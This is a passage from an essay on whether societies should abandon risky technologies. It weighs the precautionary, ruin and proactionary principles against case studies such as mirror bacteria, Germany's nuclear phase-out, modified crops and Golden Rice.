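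That is a moratorium on certain applications, and it gives little support to abandoning a whole field. In the model, every industry eventually adopts the new technology unless a disaster occurs, and the technology keeps improving even where nobody is allowed to use it. People also learn about the danger at the same speed however little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledged that early use might increase the risk or teach people to use the technology safely. If people could learn only through use, they would know no more about the danger after 40 years of a complete ban than they did at the start.

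The economist Joshua Gans found that making companies liable for harm after it happens often works better than restricting a technology in advance. Liability avoids banning things that turn out to be harmless. It works badly for the largest dangers, because a company cannot pay for damage worth many times its assets, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue.

### The precautionary principle

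All these calculations require a probability, and there may be no reliable one for something that nobody has built. The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules for acting against a possible serious harm before anyone has proved that the harm will occur. The weaker rules permit such action. For example, under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger rules forbid an activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters show that it is safe.

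In *Future technologies, dystopic futures and the precautionary principle* (2005), the philosopher Steve Clarke argued that no version of the precautionary principle can justify halting research in fields such as AI and genetic engineering. Versions strong enough to justify a halt give contradictory advice, and weaker versions do not support such severe restrictions.

The contradiction appears if a government bans genetic engineering because it might produce a plague. The ban might also prevent scientists from making a vaccine against a natural plague in time, and nobody can prove that it won't. A rule against anything that might cause a catastrophe therefore forbids both genetic engineering and the ban on it. The Rio wording avoids the contradiction, but a government could satisfy it by inspecting laboratories instead of banning the technology.

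A weak version of the precautionary principle can leave much undecided, as a 1995 French law shows. It called for "effective and proportionate" measures at an economically acceptable cost. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005) objected that nobody can say which measures are proportionate to an unknown harm. They also doubted that more research would always help, because scientists sometimes discover that a subject is more complicated than they had thought. They wrote that officials who apply the principle usually end up weighing costs and benefits in the ordinary way.

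Clarke's contradiction arises most easily when a rule requires very little evidence, because people can imagine a catastrophe on each side. A rule that counts only credible threats may favour one side. For instance, biologists have explained in detail how mirror bacteria could cause a catastrophe, and nobody has described a comparable one from not making them. The contradiction is harder to escape when a ban covers a whole field, because a wider ban is more likely to take away a defence against some other credible threat.

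### When to avoid the worst case

One way to choose without probabilities is to pick the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. Philosophers call this rule *maximin*. As a general guide to life it is absurd, since the worst outcome of crossing a road is death. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), defended it only under certain conditions, most of which he took from John Rawls's theory of justice:

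- Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable results.
- The threats under consideration are realistic.

Mirror bacteria come close to meeting all four conditions. Chemists can make mirror-image drugs without the bacteria, so people would give up little by never creating them. Genetic engineering as a whole fails the second condition, because patients care a great deal about the medicines it provides. Superintelligence is a disputed case. A healthy person in a rich country may not want much more than she has, but someone with a fatal disease may care enormously about a possible cure.

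The third condition implies that the cautious option must be acceptable. If a ban could leave the world exposed to a plague as terrible as the outcome it is meant to prevent, maximin gives no reason to prefer the ban. Gardiner's version therefore avoids Clarke's contradiction by applying to fewer cases, and those cases more often involve specific capabilities than whole fields.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar whose criticism of strong precaution Clarke had drawn on, later defended a version of precaution for catastrophes. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he argued that governments should take extremely large harms seriously even when they are unlikely, and should be willing to pay for extra protection, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance. But he thought they should also consider what the protection costs and whether it creates dangers of its own.

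How much difference this makes depends on how much extra weight a government gives to catastrophic losses. In the earlier example of a field with ten uses worth 10 each, suppose that the dangerous use carried an expected loss of 80. Banning the whole field would give up benefits worth 100 to prevent that loss. A government that counted catastrophic losses at one and a half times their expected size would treat the loss as 120 and might ban the field. But if it could ban only the dangerous use, it would get the same protection and give up only 10. Sunstein's version can justify giving up more for safety, but it does not justify banning a whole field when a narrower ban would work as well.

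### The ruin argument

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, and four co-authors proposed a far stricter version in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read et al., 2014). They based it on the idea of *ruin*, a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler who loses everything, for example, cannot play the next round, however good its odds.

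Some have argued that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable, because repeated risks add up. If each gamble carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, the overall chance of ruin passes one half after about 6,900 gambles.

They also argued that because extinction lasts forever, its harm should be counted as infinite. Even a tiny probability multiplied by an infinite harm is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. They wanted supporters of any action that might cause global ruin to show with near-certainty that it was safe. They applied this rule only to harm that is irreversible and can spread through a whole system. For local harm, they accepted the usual weighing of harms against benefits.

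A problem with the argument from infinity is that if every chance of extinction is infinitely bad, a one in a billion chance is as bad as a 50% chance, and there is no reason to reduce the second to the first. Giving up a field might also carry some tiny chance of extinction, so Clarke's contradiction applies here too. Taleb and colleagues accepted that some risks are practically zero, noting that life on Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. This is sensible, but deciding which new risks are practically zero still requires estimating their probability.

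The argument from repetition requires a risk that keeps returning without shrinking fast enough, though it does not require infinity. If a yearly risk falls fast enough, as in the earlier example, people can run it forever and still have a good chance of surviving. A more workable rule would be to choose the option with the lowest total chance of ruin, and to consider other drawbacks only when the options are about equally safe. This rule could still favour abandoning a technology, but only after people had counted the dangers of doing without it.

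### Modified crops and nuclear power

Taleb and colleagues condemned genetically modified organisms as a class, but not nuclear power. A reactor accident can do terrible damage, they wrote, but scientists have studied such accidents closely and the damage would be far from global. Governments can therefore weigh the costs and benefits of nuclear power, at least in small amounts. If countries used it on a very large scale, Taleb and colleagues would want to apply the precautionary principle to it too.

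They thought modified crops were different because the harm could not be contained. Modified plants can breed with wild relatives, and nobody can then remove the new genes from the wild population. By 2014, almost 90 per cent of maize and 94 per cent of soya grown in America was genetically modified. Since maize goes into many processed foods, a hidden health risk would affect many people at once.

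They also rejected the argument that farmers have always modified crops by selective breeding. Traditional breeders made small changes in many places over generations, so a harmful variety usually failed locally. Engineers can insert a fish gene into a tomato, and farmers may plant the result over vast areas before anyone knows its long-term effects.

One weakness in this case is that something can spread widely without causing ruin. A gene could reach every maize field in the world and do little harm. Taleb and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that scientists can recognise a systemic risk without knowing exactly how the damage would occur. But many other things spread through the world's food supply, including new crop varieties from ordinary breeding. If the ability to spread were enough, the principle would forbid those too.

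Much of the danger that Taleb and colleagues described comes from growing the same plant everywhere. They illustrated it with the nineteenth-century potato famine, which involved no genetic engineering. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15 per cent of the American maize crop because most of the plants shared a weakness that conventional breeders had introduced. Taleb and colleagues agreed that uniform crops are dangerous by themselves, but thought genetic engineering made them much more so. A rule requiring farmers to grow a greater variety of crops would address the shared weakness directly and cover conventional crops as well.

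The contrast with traditional breeding is also less clear than they suggested. Since the mid-twentieth century, breeders have used radiation and chemicals to produce random mutations, often changing many genes at once, and have sold the resulting varieties widely. These plants did not go through centuries of local selection either. Anyone who condemns engineered crops for being new and widespread has to explain why the mutation-bred ones are acceptable.

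Finally, the class of genetically modified organisms is too broad. It includes bacteria that make insulin in sealed vats and crops that farmers plant in the open. The crops also differ in whether they can breed with wild relatives and whether the new gene would help a wild plant survive. For example, a gene that protects against weedkiller is of little use to a wild plant where nobody sprays weedkiller. These differences support judging each organism separately, even under a very cautious rule.

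Taleb and colleagues were right, however, that a good safety record cannot by itself rule out a rare catastrophe. A technology with a 10 per cent risk of disaster every year would still have about a 4 per cent chance of going 30 years without one. A much smaller yearly risk would usually produce no disaster in that time. The field evidence on modified crops is therefore useful mainly when combined with an understanding of how genes and plants behave.

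They were more lenient about nuclear power. They considered accidents and waste, which are mostly local, but the machines that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a nuclear war would not stay local. If nuclear power makes such a war even slightly more likely, it may come closer to their idea of ruin than modified maize does. Mirror bacteria fit the idea better than either, but they would come from one capability, so a person could accept most of the ruin argument and still allow the rest of genetic engineering.

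### Life without the technology

In *The Great Downside Dilemma for Risky Emerging Technologies*, Seth Baum (2014) asked readers whether they would play Russian roulette for a million dollars. With one bullet in six chambers, the risk of death is about 17 per cent, and he guessed that most would refuse. But a poor person with an illness she could not afford to cure might reasonably accept the same gamble, because her life without the money would be worse.

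Baum thought civilisation faces a similar dilemma when a technology could greatly improve life but might also destroy everything. His main climate example was a plan to cool the Earth by putting particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight. The particles would fall out within five or ten years, so people would have to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped this work, temperatures would rise quickly when the survivors were least able to cope. Baum thought the two disasters together could, in the worst case, cause human extinction.

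Whether to take that risk depends partly on how hot the Earth would otherwise become. In some scenarios Baum described, heat and humidity across much of the world's land would at times exceed what the human body can survive. People facing such a future might accept a danger that would be foolish in a milder climate. He contrasted this with a radio message that astronomers sent from Arecibo in Puerto Rico in 1974 towards stars 25,000 light years away. They were not responding to an emergency, and nobody knew whether contact with aliens would be safe.

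The break-even formula can include this comparison. Another danger of extinction justifies taking more risk with a new technology only if the technology would reduce that danger. Suppose that, without the technology, there is a 10 per cent chance that something else will cause extinction. If the technology would remove that danger and also raise the value of a surviving future from 100 to 125, the most risk worth taking rises from 20 to 28 per cent. If the technology would leave the other danger in place, the limit stays at 20 per cent, because that danger reduces the expected value of the future by the same proportion with or without the technology.

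People may also have safer ways to improve their situation. If other methods could raise the value of a future without the technology from 100 to 115, the limit on acceptable risk would fall from 20 per cent to 8. Governments can cut greenhouse gas emissions, for example, instead of waiting until the climate is bad enough to justify blocking sunlight. Bostrom's comparison with surgery is likewise most persuasive if the patient has no other treatment. In the LessWrong discussion, he agreed that medical progress in extending life would be a reason to wait longer for superintelligence, but noted that such progress had been slow.

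## The presumption in favour of finding safe uses

People often have to decide about a technology before anyone can put a trustworthy number on its danger. While they argue, work in the field either carries on or stops, so they need a default. The presumption in favour of safe uses is the default that it carries on. It has three parts:

1. Work in a field may continue unless someone gives strong reasons for stopping all of it.
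2. Meanwhile, researchers and regulators look for safe ways to use the field, and restrict particular capabilities or applications where necessary.
3. If the reasons against the field are strong enough, they defeat the presumption and the work should stop.

The burden of proof therefore falls on those who want to abandon the field. A government can presume that a field should continue and still require evidence that each product is safe. For example, a company has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, but pharmacologists don't have to justify pharmacology as a whole. The Cato Institute's *Exorcists versus Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, a 1983 magazine article, calls this kind of advance licensing "screening". It contrasts screening with "standard setting", in which a business operates freely until the government tells it to do something differently.

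A burden of proof also needs a standard for how much proof is enough. Suppose that B is the loss from stopping a safe field, L is the loss from continuing a dangerous one, and p is the probability that the field is dangerous. Stopping is better on average when p is greater than B/(B + L). If the two losses are equal, opponents have to show that the field is more likely than not to be dangerous. If L is 99 times B, a probability above 1 per cent is enough. A person can therefore accept the presumption and still want to stop a field to prevent an unlikely catastrophe.

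The people best placed to collect the evidence may not want to. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, point out that how much people want to know before acting depends on what they stand to gain or lose. Companies that produce fossil fuels profit from starting early and do not bear all the harm from contamination, while neighbours worried about their water would rather wait. If the burden of proof falls on the neighbours but only the company has the data, the neighbours may fail to prove a real danger. The presumption is fair only if it requires developers to test for hazards and disclose what they find.

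### The hidden cost of saying no

The physicist Freeman Dyson gave the best-known argument for the presumption in "The Hidden Cost of Saying No", published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in June 1975. He argued that people who refuse a technology rarely count the victims of the refusal. A patient injured by a new drug can complain, but a patient who dies because nobody developed a drug does not know that it could have existed. Dyson's examples included drug research and the 1974 letter in which Berg and colleagues asked biologists to postpone some experiments.

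Berg wrote to Dyson that the biologists had advised waiting, not refusing. Dyson (1975) replied that he was worried less about losing money than about losing time, flexibility and "freedom from bureaucratic vexations". He thought the biologists had said nothing about the harm delay would do to people because scientists who claim to work for the good of humanity sound like hypocrites, so they prefer to say they work for fun. At the Salk Institute in California, even people studying tumour viruses had been quick to tell him that they were not primarily interested in curing cancer.

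As an outsider, Dyson felt free to speak for the people who might benefit. He thought the fate of "the starving millions of India" might depend on a technique that came from Berg's experiments, and that the chance to help them justified risks that curiosity alone would not. He added that poverty was a more serious threat to health than recombinant DNA.

His example has not held up well. India did learn to feed many more people, but mainly through conventional breeding, irrigation and fertiliser. The only genetically modified crop its farmers have adopted on a large scale is cotton. The first large group to benefit from recombinant DNA was people with diabetes. Dyson was right that somebody had a stake in the experiments, but it was hard to know in advance who.

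The people whom a refusal protects can be just as hard to identify. In 1960 Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration held up approval of the sedative thalidomide because she wanted better evidence of its safety. Americans know what she spared them only because the drug was sold in other countries, where about 10,000 children were born with missing or damaged limbs. If every country had refused it, someone might now cite thalidomide as a useful sedative lost to excessive caution. Dyson's argument is a good reason to estimate the harm from refusing a technology, but not to assume that it is greater than the harm from approving it.

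### Unforeseen uses and new defences

An estimate of what people would lose by giving up a field will leave out uses that nobody has thought of. *New Directions* (2010), a report on synthetic biology by the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, gives several examples of discoveries with unexpected results. Alexander Fleming found penicillin in 1928 after noticing that bacteria did not grow near the mould on a contaminated dish. The internet began in the 1960s as a way for American defence researchers to share data.

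These examples are successes, but some surprises are bad, such as the mousepox virus that overcame a vaccine. People can usually pursue the good surprises and drop the bad ones, so uncertainty about what a field will produce is often a reason to keep it. This advantage disappears if a single person can exploit a bad surprise after everyone else has dropped it.

Unforeseen uses are a stronger argument against abandoning a field than against banning one capability. Nobody knows which part of genetic engineering will produce the next important medicine. Closing the whole field would prevent that medicine, while a ban on making viruses more contagious would probably not affect it.

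A field may also produce the defences against its own dangers. Glenn Reynolds, a law professor who served on the Foresight Institute's board, argued this in reply to Joy. The institute's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"* quotes him suggesting that dangerous uses of nanotechnology might have an advantage at first, but that people could probably contain them once the technology matured. He thought limits like those Joy proposed might slow the constructive work and so lengthen "the window of vulnerability".

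Suppose a dangerous machine becomes possible in year 10 and a defence against it in year 16. If the risk of disaster during that six-year gap is 2 per cent a year, the total risk is about 11 per cent. Now suppose restrictions delay the machine by four years and the defence by ten. The gap grows to 12 years and the total risk to about 22 per cent. If the restrictions delayed both by the same amount, the gap would start later but still last six years. If they delayed only the machine, by six years or more, there would be no gap.

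Reynolds is therefore right only about restrictions that slow the defence more than the danger. A ban on a whole field could easily do that, because the people working on defences are likely to obey it. A ban on a dangerous capability is more likely to do the opposite. If no defence will ever exist, the period of danger never ends, and faster research only makes it start sooner.

In *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, Max More called for faster work on defences against nanotechnology and engineered germs, but did not claim that this required every dangerous capability. He accepted that there might be a place for voluntarily giving up "inherently dangerous means where safer technological paths are available". Mirror life is one such case, since researchers can study defences against mirror bacteria without making any.

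### Freedom of inquiry

Joy's definition of relinquishment included limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Many scientists object to such limits whether or not the research has practical benefits. During the recombinant DNA controversy, Philip Handler, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, defended experiments as part of the freedom to inquire. In *Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research*, he distinguished supporters of regulation who were concerned about public health from those who, he thought, wanted to use government power to suppress the ideas that research might produce.

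His distinction is useful, but an experiment is an action as well as a way of learning. Freedom of thought does not entitle a doctor to test a drug on patients without their consent. Someone who works with a contagious virus puts neighbours at risk without their agreement. The bioethics commission strongly defended intellectual freedom but said that academic freedom does not protect dangerous research that lacks adequate safeguards. It also rejected the idea that scientists ought to do something merely because they can.

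More went further in valuing inquiry, writing that even if relinquishment improved humanity's chances of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice for people who value the unfettered search for knowledge. This position is hard to defend when the danger is extinction, which would also end inquiry. Freedom of inquiry is a good reason to make opponents of research justify a ban, and to prefer banning an experiment to banning a subject. But it does not determine how much danger other people should have to accept.

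### The proactionary principle and prudent vigilance

Max More turned the presumption into a set of rules in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005). The principle grew out of a 2004 meeting of the Extropy Institute, which he co-founded, and he intended it as an alternative to the precautionary principle. It puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a restriction. Under the principle, decision-makers should count the opportunities lost by abandoning a technology, treat natural and technological risks alike, and restrict an activity only if the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable. They should also set a date to review the decision.

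Five years later, the American bioethics commission rejected both this approach and the precautionary principle. President Obama had asked for its advice in May 2010, after researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterial genome from chemicals and used it to run a living cell. Their work was part of synthetic biology, which uses engineering methods to give organisms new functions. The commission thought it would be unwise to halt the field until scientists had identified and reduced all its risks, and equally unwise to "let science rip". It recommended "prudent vigilance", which meant letting the research continue while the government kept assessing its benefits and dangers.

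| | Proactionary principle | Prudent vigilance |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to make the case | Anyone who proposes a restriction | Anyone who wants to limit research, but a risk assessment should come before the release of an organism |
| Unproven dangers | Deal with known and proven threats first | Monitor possible dangers as the field develops |
| When to restrict | When harm is severe and significantly probable | When the perceived risk is too great to proceed without limits |
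| Who keeps watch | Disinterested experts and review panels | Government agencies, coordinated from the president's office, and scientists themselves |
| Review | At a time set in advance | Continuous, with several first reviews due within 18 months |

The commission was close to More on whether to abandon a field, though it called its own position a middle ground. Both would have let synthetic biology continue unless there was a strong reason to stop it, and they disagreed mainly about how much supervision it needed. The commission also endorsed "regulatory parsimony", meaning only as much oversight as necessary, partly because excessive restrictions could keep researchers from developing safeguards.

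More's rules are weakest on rare catastrophes. Suppose that one threat will certainly kill a million people and another has a one in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion, which is an expected eight million deaths. More prefers measures with the highest expected value and gives priority to preventing irreversible harm, which would favour dealing with the second threat. But he also puts proven threats ahead of hypothetical ones, which would favour dealing with the first. A government could follow his principle carefully and still neglect a danger like mirror bacteria because it was unproven and decades away.

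Critics of the commission thought it was too trusting. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Bioethics Commission on Synthetic Biology* describes a letter in which civil society groups complained that the commission had ignored the precautionary principle, reviewed environmental risks inadequately and relied on industry self-regulation. They also thought it had too much faith in "suicide genes", which are meant to kill an organism that escapes. Journalists disagreed about what the commission had recommended. A *Washington Post* headline said that it urged caution, while the *New York Times* said that it had given synthetic biology a green light.

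Mirror life has since partly supported the critics' case. The commission suggested making organisms depend on nutrients that do not exist outside the laboratory, but Adamala and colleagues later rejected this safeguard for mirror bacteria. The scientists' warning also came five years after the National Science Foundation had funded work towards mirror cells. Vigilance did work, since scientists in the field recognised the danger before anyone had made the organism. But it depended on some of them choosing to investigate their own project, and on the project being difficult enough to give them time.

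### Germany's nuclear reactors

Economists have tried to measure some of the hidden costs that Dyson described. This is difficult because they have to estimate what would have happened if people had made a different choice. The German nuclear phase-out is one of the better cases because power companies record their hourly electricity output.

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government closed eight of the country's 17 reactors within months, and the last three shut in April 2023. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha trained an algorithm on hourly data to predict each power plant's output from demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and other conditions. They then compared Germany with and without the closures, and estimated the social cost of the closures at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused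 by air pollution.

An earlier version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), gives more detail for the years up to 2017. The closures cut nuclear output by about 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal supplied 28.5 terawatt-hours of the replacement, extra net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3. Carbon dioxide emissions rose by about 36 million tonnes a year, and air pollution killed an estimated 1,100 more people a year. A second method, based on pollution monitor readings, put the cost of early deaths about half as high, which implies around 540 deaths a year.

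Closing reactors also reduced the risk of an accident and the amount of nuclear waste. Jarvis and colleagues valued these benefits at about $0.2 billion a year, or $2 billion if the cost per unit of electricity was ten times as high. Their conclusion can also be checked against the accident record. Estimates of the total cost of Fukushima run from $330 billion to $750 billion. For the closures to be worth €3 billion to €8 billion a year, the closed reactors would have had to cause an accident of that size roughly every 40 to 250 years. There were eight to ten of them for most of the period, so this means at least one accident every 2,500 reactor-years or so. The world has had two such accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Two accidents are too few to estimate the risk precisely, but the true risk would have to be several times the historical rate to justify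 the closures.

The most serious objection is that Germany might have built less wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors. Morris (2019), in *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously*, argued that critics of the phase-out wrongly assume the renewables would have been built anyway. Between 2010 and 2018, German nuclear output fell by 64.6 terawatt-hours while wind and solar output grew by 91.8. In France, which kept most of its reactors, wind and solar grew by only 27.4. One of Morris's readers added that the German Green movement was founded on opposition to nuclear power, and that its support had made the renewable subsidies possible. Those subsidies also helped make solar panels cheaper for the rest of the world, a benefit that a study of German power stations would not measure.

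*Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) replied in effect that coal and imports were still the main replacements after allowing for faster investment in renewables. The comparison with France is also weaker than it looks, because French electricity was already low in carbon, so France had less reason to build wind farms. But nobody can know how German politics would have gone without the phase-out, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

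Mark Delucchi, a researcher at Berkeley, made a different criticism in Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*. He said that everyone already knew coal was probably more harmful than nuclear power, and that the important question was how much nuclear energy the world should have in the long run. Jarvis answered that the German debate had been mostly about prices and carbon, with little attention to air pollution.

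Other estimates vary a good deal. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, found that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths in total. At 1,100 deaths a year, the toll would pass that number in less than six years. Jan Emblemsvåg's 2024 claim that keeping the existing reactors would have saved Germany about €600 billion counted some costs twice. Wietschel, Breitschopf and colleagues, in *Critical response to the scientific article*, showed that he had added subsidies to the cost of the renewables that those subsidies helped pay for. They compared this to a student who pays €300 a month for a car, €200 of it from her parents, and reports that the car costs €500.

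The careful studies suggest that closing working reactors while coal plants were still running probably killed people, though the exact number is uncertain. Most of the harm came from the coal that replaced the reactors, so a country with plenty of clean electricity might not lose as much by giving up nuclear power.

### Modified crops and Golden Rice

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies of modified soya, maize and cotton that were based on farm surveys or field trials. On average, adopting the crops reduced pesticide use by 37 per cent and raised yields by 22 per cent and farmers' profits by 68 per cent. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* reports that gains in yield and profit were generally larger in developing countries.

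However, an average across studies can differ from the average across the world's fields. Brookes (2026), in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*, estimated that modified crops had reduced the weight of pesticide used by only 6.5 per cent, with nearly half of the reduction coming from insect-resistant cotton. Many other modified crops tolerate weedkiller, so farmers still spray them, sometimes with less harmful products. The environmental impact, measured by an index that accounts for the type of chemical, fell by 15.3 per cent. In a companion paper, Brookes, who works for an agricultural consultancy, put the total gain in farm income over the same period at $384.9 billion, or about $106 a hectare, with slightly more than half going to developing countries.

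Farmers who adopt a new seed may already be richer or more skilled than their neighbours, in which case a simple comparison would exaggerate the seed's effect. The gains from growing a crop in one place are also a poor measure of the loss from banning it in another. Insect-resistant cotton may be very valuable to an Indian farmer with a serious bollworm problem, but its value there is little guide to what German farmers lose by not growing modified maize. If nobody had developed modified crops, plant breeders would have spent the money on something else, perhaps with some success. The figures make it very unlikely that giving up modified crops everywhere would have caused no loss, but they do not measure how large the loss would have been.

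Estimates of the harm done by delaying Golden Rice depend heavily on the alternative that researchers imagine. The rice makes beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A can blind or kill young children. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated in 2014 that a decade's delay in approving the rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India. In their model, approval is hard to reverse and waiting brings new information, so a cautious government may wait even when the benefits are somewhat larger than the costs. They estimated that, to explain such a long wait, the government must have perceived the costs of approval as at least $199 million a year, which they took as a measure of the opposition's economic power.

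That figure is inferred from the delay, not taken from any record of what officials believed. It also depends on the assumption that farmers could have had the rice since about 2000. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and scientists did not announce a much richer one until 2005. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute reported that a later version had yielded less in trials than the local varieties farmers preferred. Plant breeding therefore caused some of the delay, although strict regulation can also slow breeding by making field trials difficult. Vitamin A capsules also protect children, so the more of them a country distributes, the fewer lives the rice would save.

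After critics raised concerns about these results, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, kept their main conclusion that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of healthy years of life and billions of dollars. Some loss is plausible, but the total is much less certain than the German total because no large population had eaten the rice, so researchers had to predict its benefits. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

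None of these countries had banned genetic engineering. The screening of individual products delayed Golden Rice, and such screening is compatible with the presumption. Letting a field continue is not enough to secure its benefits if almost no product can meet the required standard of proof.

The European Union has been moving away from such a standard for some edited plants. In 2018 its highest court ruled that plants made with newer methods such as CRISPR fell under the strict law on modified organisms, even if conventional breeding could have produced the same change. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on separate rules for "new genomic techniques". Once officials have verified that an edited plant could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, it would be exempt from most of the requirements for modified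 organisms, although its seed would carry a label. Plants with more extensive changes and those edited to tolerate weedkiller would stay under the stricter rules. The agreement would shift the burden of proof for one group of plants, defined by what has changed in the plant and not only by the method used.

### Why past survival proves little

People who favour the presumption often point out that humanity has survived all its inventions so far and gained enormously from most of them. The sociologist Steve Fuller, writing for the technology think tank IEET, argued that people lack the power to annihilate humanity and can recover from their mistakes. He gave the example of the Cold War, when preparations for a nuclear war that never happened led to the internet and other useful inventions.

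But if a disaster had killed everyone, nobody would be left to study the record. Suppose each century's inventions carry a 1 per cent risk of extinction in some worlds and a 50 per cent risk in others. About 97 per cent of the first group would survive three centuries, compared with 12.5 per cent of the second, yet survivors in both groups would look back on a record with no extinctions. Philosophers disagree about how far survivors should discount such a record, but it is clearly weaker evidence than a record that would still have existed if things had gone badly.

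Even taken at face value, the record cannot rule out a substantial risk. Suppose that people have developed 100 major technologies and none has caused extinction. If each had carried a 3 per cent risk of doing so, humanity would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of surviving them all. So 100 successes are only just enough to cast serious doubt on a 3 per cent risk, which is higher than many of Jones's cut-offs. No list of past technologies is long enough to show that the next one has a risk of less than one in 1,000.

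Smaller disasters are better evidence, because people survive to record them. No invention has yet killed a tenth of humanity. If technologies often came close to ending civilisation, history would probably contain several disasters of that size. This record is reassuring about technologies that can do harm on many scales, such as conventional weapons, but less so about an organism that either fails to spread or spreads everywhere.

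The next technology may also be unlike the earlier ones. Joy expected "whole new classes of accidents and abuses". If he was right, the average result of earlier inventions is a poor guide to the next one, just as the accident rate for all drivers is a poor guide to the risk from a drunk driver.

Supporters of the presumption can fairly answer that people have often believed their own technology to be the exception. Many thought so about recombinant DNA in the 1970s, but the epidemics they feared did not happen. A critic who claims that a technology is an exception should therefore be able to explain how it would cause a disaster and why ordinary responses would fail, as Adamala and colleagues did for mirror bacteria. Saying only that a technology is powerful and new is not enough, because that was also true of electricity.

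However, critics should not have to prove that the disaster will happen. For some dangers, the only conclusive proof would be the disaster itself, so if a government required such proof, critics could not overturn the presumption until it was too late.

### What would defeat the presumption

The arguments for the presumption assume that people can correct mistakes, separate good uses from bad ones, develop defences and gain something they could not easily get elsewhere. Four conditions would remove these assumptions and so defeat it:

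1. The field could cause irreversible harm on a vast scale, and there is a credible account of how.
2. No narrower limit would prevent most of that harm.
3. No defence is likely to be ready in time, either from the field itself or from elsewhere.
4. People could get most of the benefits in another way.

In terms of B/(B + L), the first and third conditions make L larger, because the harm is greater and nothing reduces it. The fourth makes B smaller. Each change lowers the probability of danger needed to justify stopping. The fourth condition is a matter of degree, because if the possible harm is large enough, people may have to give up benefits that they cannot replace.

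The second condition is stricter. If banning one capability would protect as well as banning the whole field, no amount of danger is a reason to give up the rest. The narrow ban may still be the better choice even if it protects somewhat less. Proposals to abandon a whole field fail this condition more often than any other.

| What people might give up | Irreversible harm on a vast scale? | Would no narrower limit work? | Is there no adequate defence? | Are the benefits available elsewhere? |
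|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror bacteria | Credible | Yes, since built-in safeguards could fail | Probably | Mostly, through chemistry |
| All work with mirror molecules | Only if it leads to mirror bacteria | No, a ban can stop well short of the organism | Probably none against the bacteria | Often not |
| Genetic engineering | Possible, through an engineered pathogen | No, a ban can cover the dangerous experiments | Partly, and the field supplies many defences | Often not |
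| Modified crops | Nobody has shown a credible route | No, regulators can judge each crop | Farmers can withdraw many crops, but not genes that have spread to wild plants | Partly, through conventional breeding |
| Nuclear power | Not from accidents, but possibly by helping weapons to spread | Partly, through inspection and limits on enrichment | Little against a large nuclear war | Increasingly, through wind and solar |

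Mirror bacteria come closest to meeting all four conditions, but they are a capability rather than a whole field. The whole fields in the table fail the second condition, at least in part. Nuclear power is the hardest to judge, because inspectors may not catch a government that uses its civil plants to make bombs. Someone who thinks inspection will fail, and that the resulting war would do irreversible damage, could reasonably conclude that the presumption no longer applies to nuclear power.

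The answers can also change. The cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by more than four-fifths during the 2010s, so many countries could now replace reactors more cheaply than Germany could in 2011. Aircraft fuel or a rare medicine may still have no good substitute. A government that keeps a field because its benefits are irreplaceable should check periodically whether that is still true. If it has banned a capability, it should also check whether someone has since found a defence against it.

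## Pausing compared with abandoning

A pause looks the same as a ban while it lasts, because the work has stopped. They differ in what has to happen before anyone may start again. Scientists who ask for a pause are often taken to be asking for a ban, and in June 1975 Berg wrote to Dyson to correct that impression.

### Four ways for a pause to end

A pause can have a *fixed term*, such as ten years. It can have a *safety condition* and last until researchers meet it, such as by showing that a new germ cannot escape from the laboratory. It can have a *consent condition* and last until the public or its representatives agree to the work. It can also have no stated end. Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Germline genome editing* that an open-ended stop is not really a moratorium.

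The exit condition also determines who bears the burden of proof. When a fixed term runs out, work resumes unless somebody makes the case for extending the pause. Under a safety or consent condition, the pause continues until somebody makes the case for ending it. A fixed term may run out before anyone has learned anything, though, and a safety or consent condition may be impossible to meet.

### What the 1974 letter asked for

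*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg and others, raised concerns about *Escherichia coli*, the usual host for recombinant DNA, because it lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. The paper asked biologists to defer two types of experiment. One gave antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, to strains of bacteria that lacked it. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. For experiments with DNA from animals, the paper asked only that biologists think carefully first.

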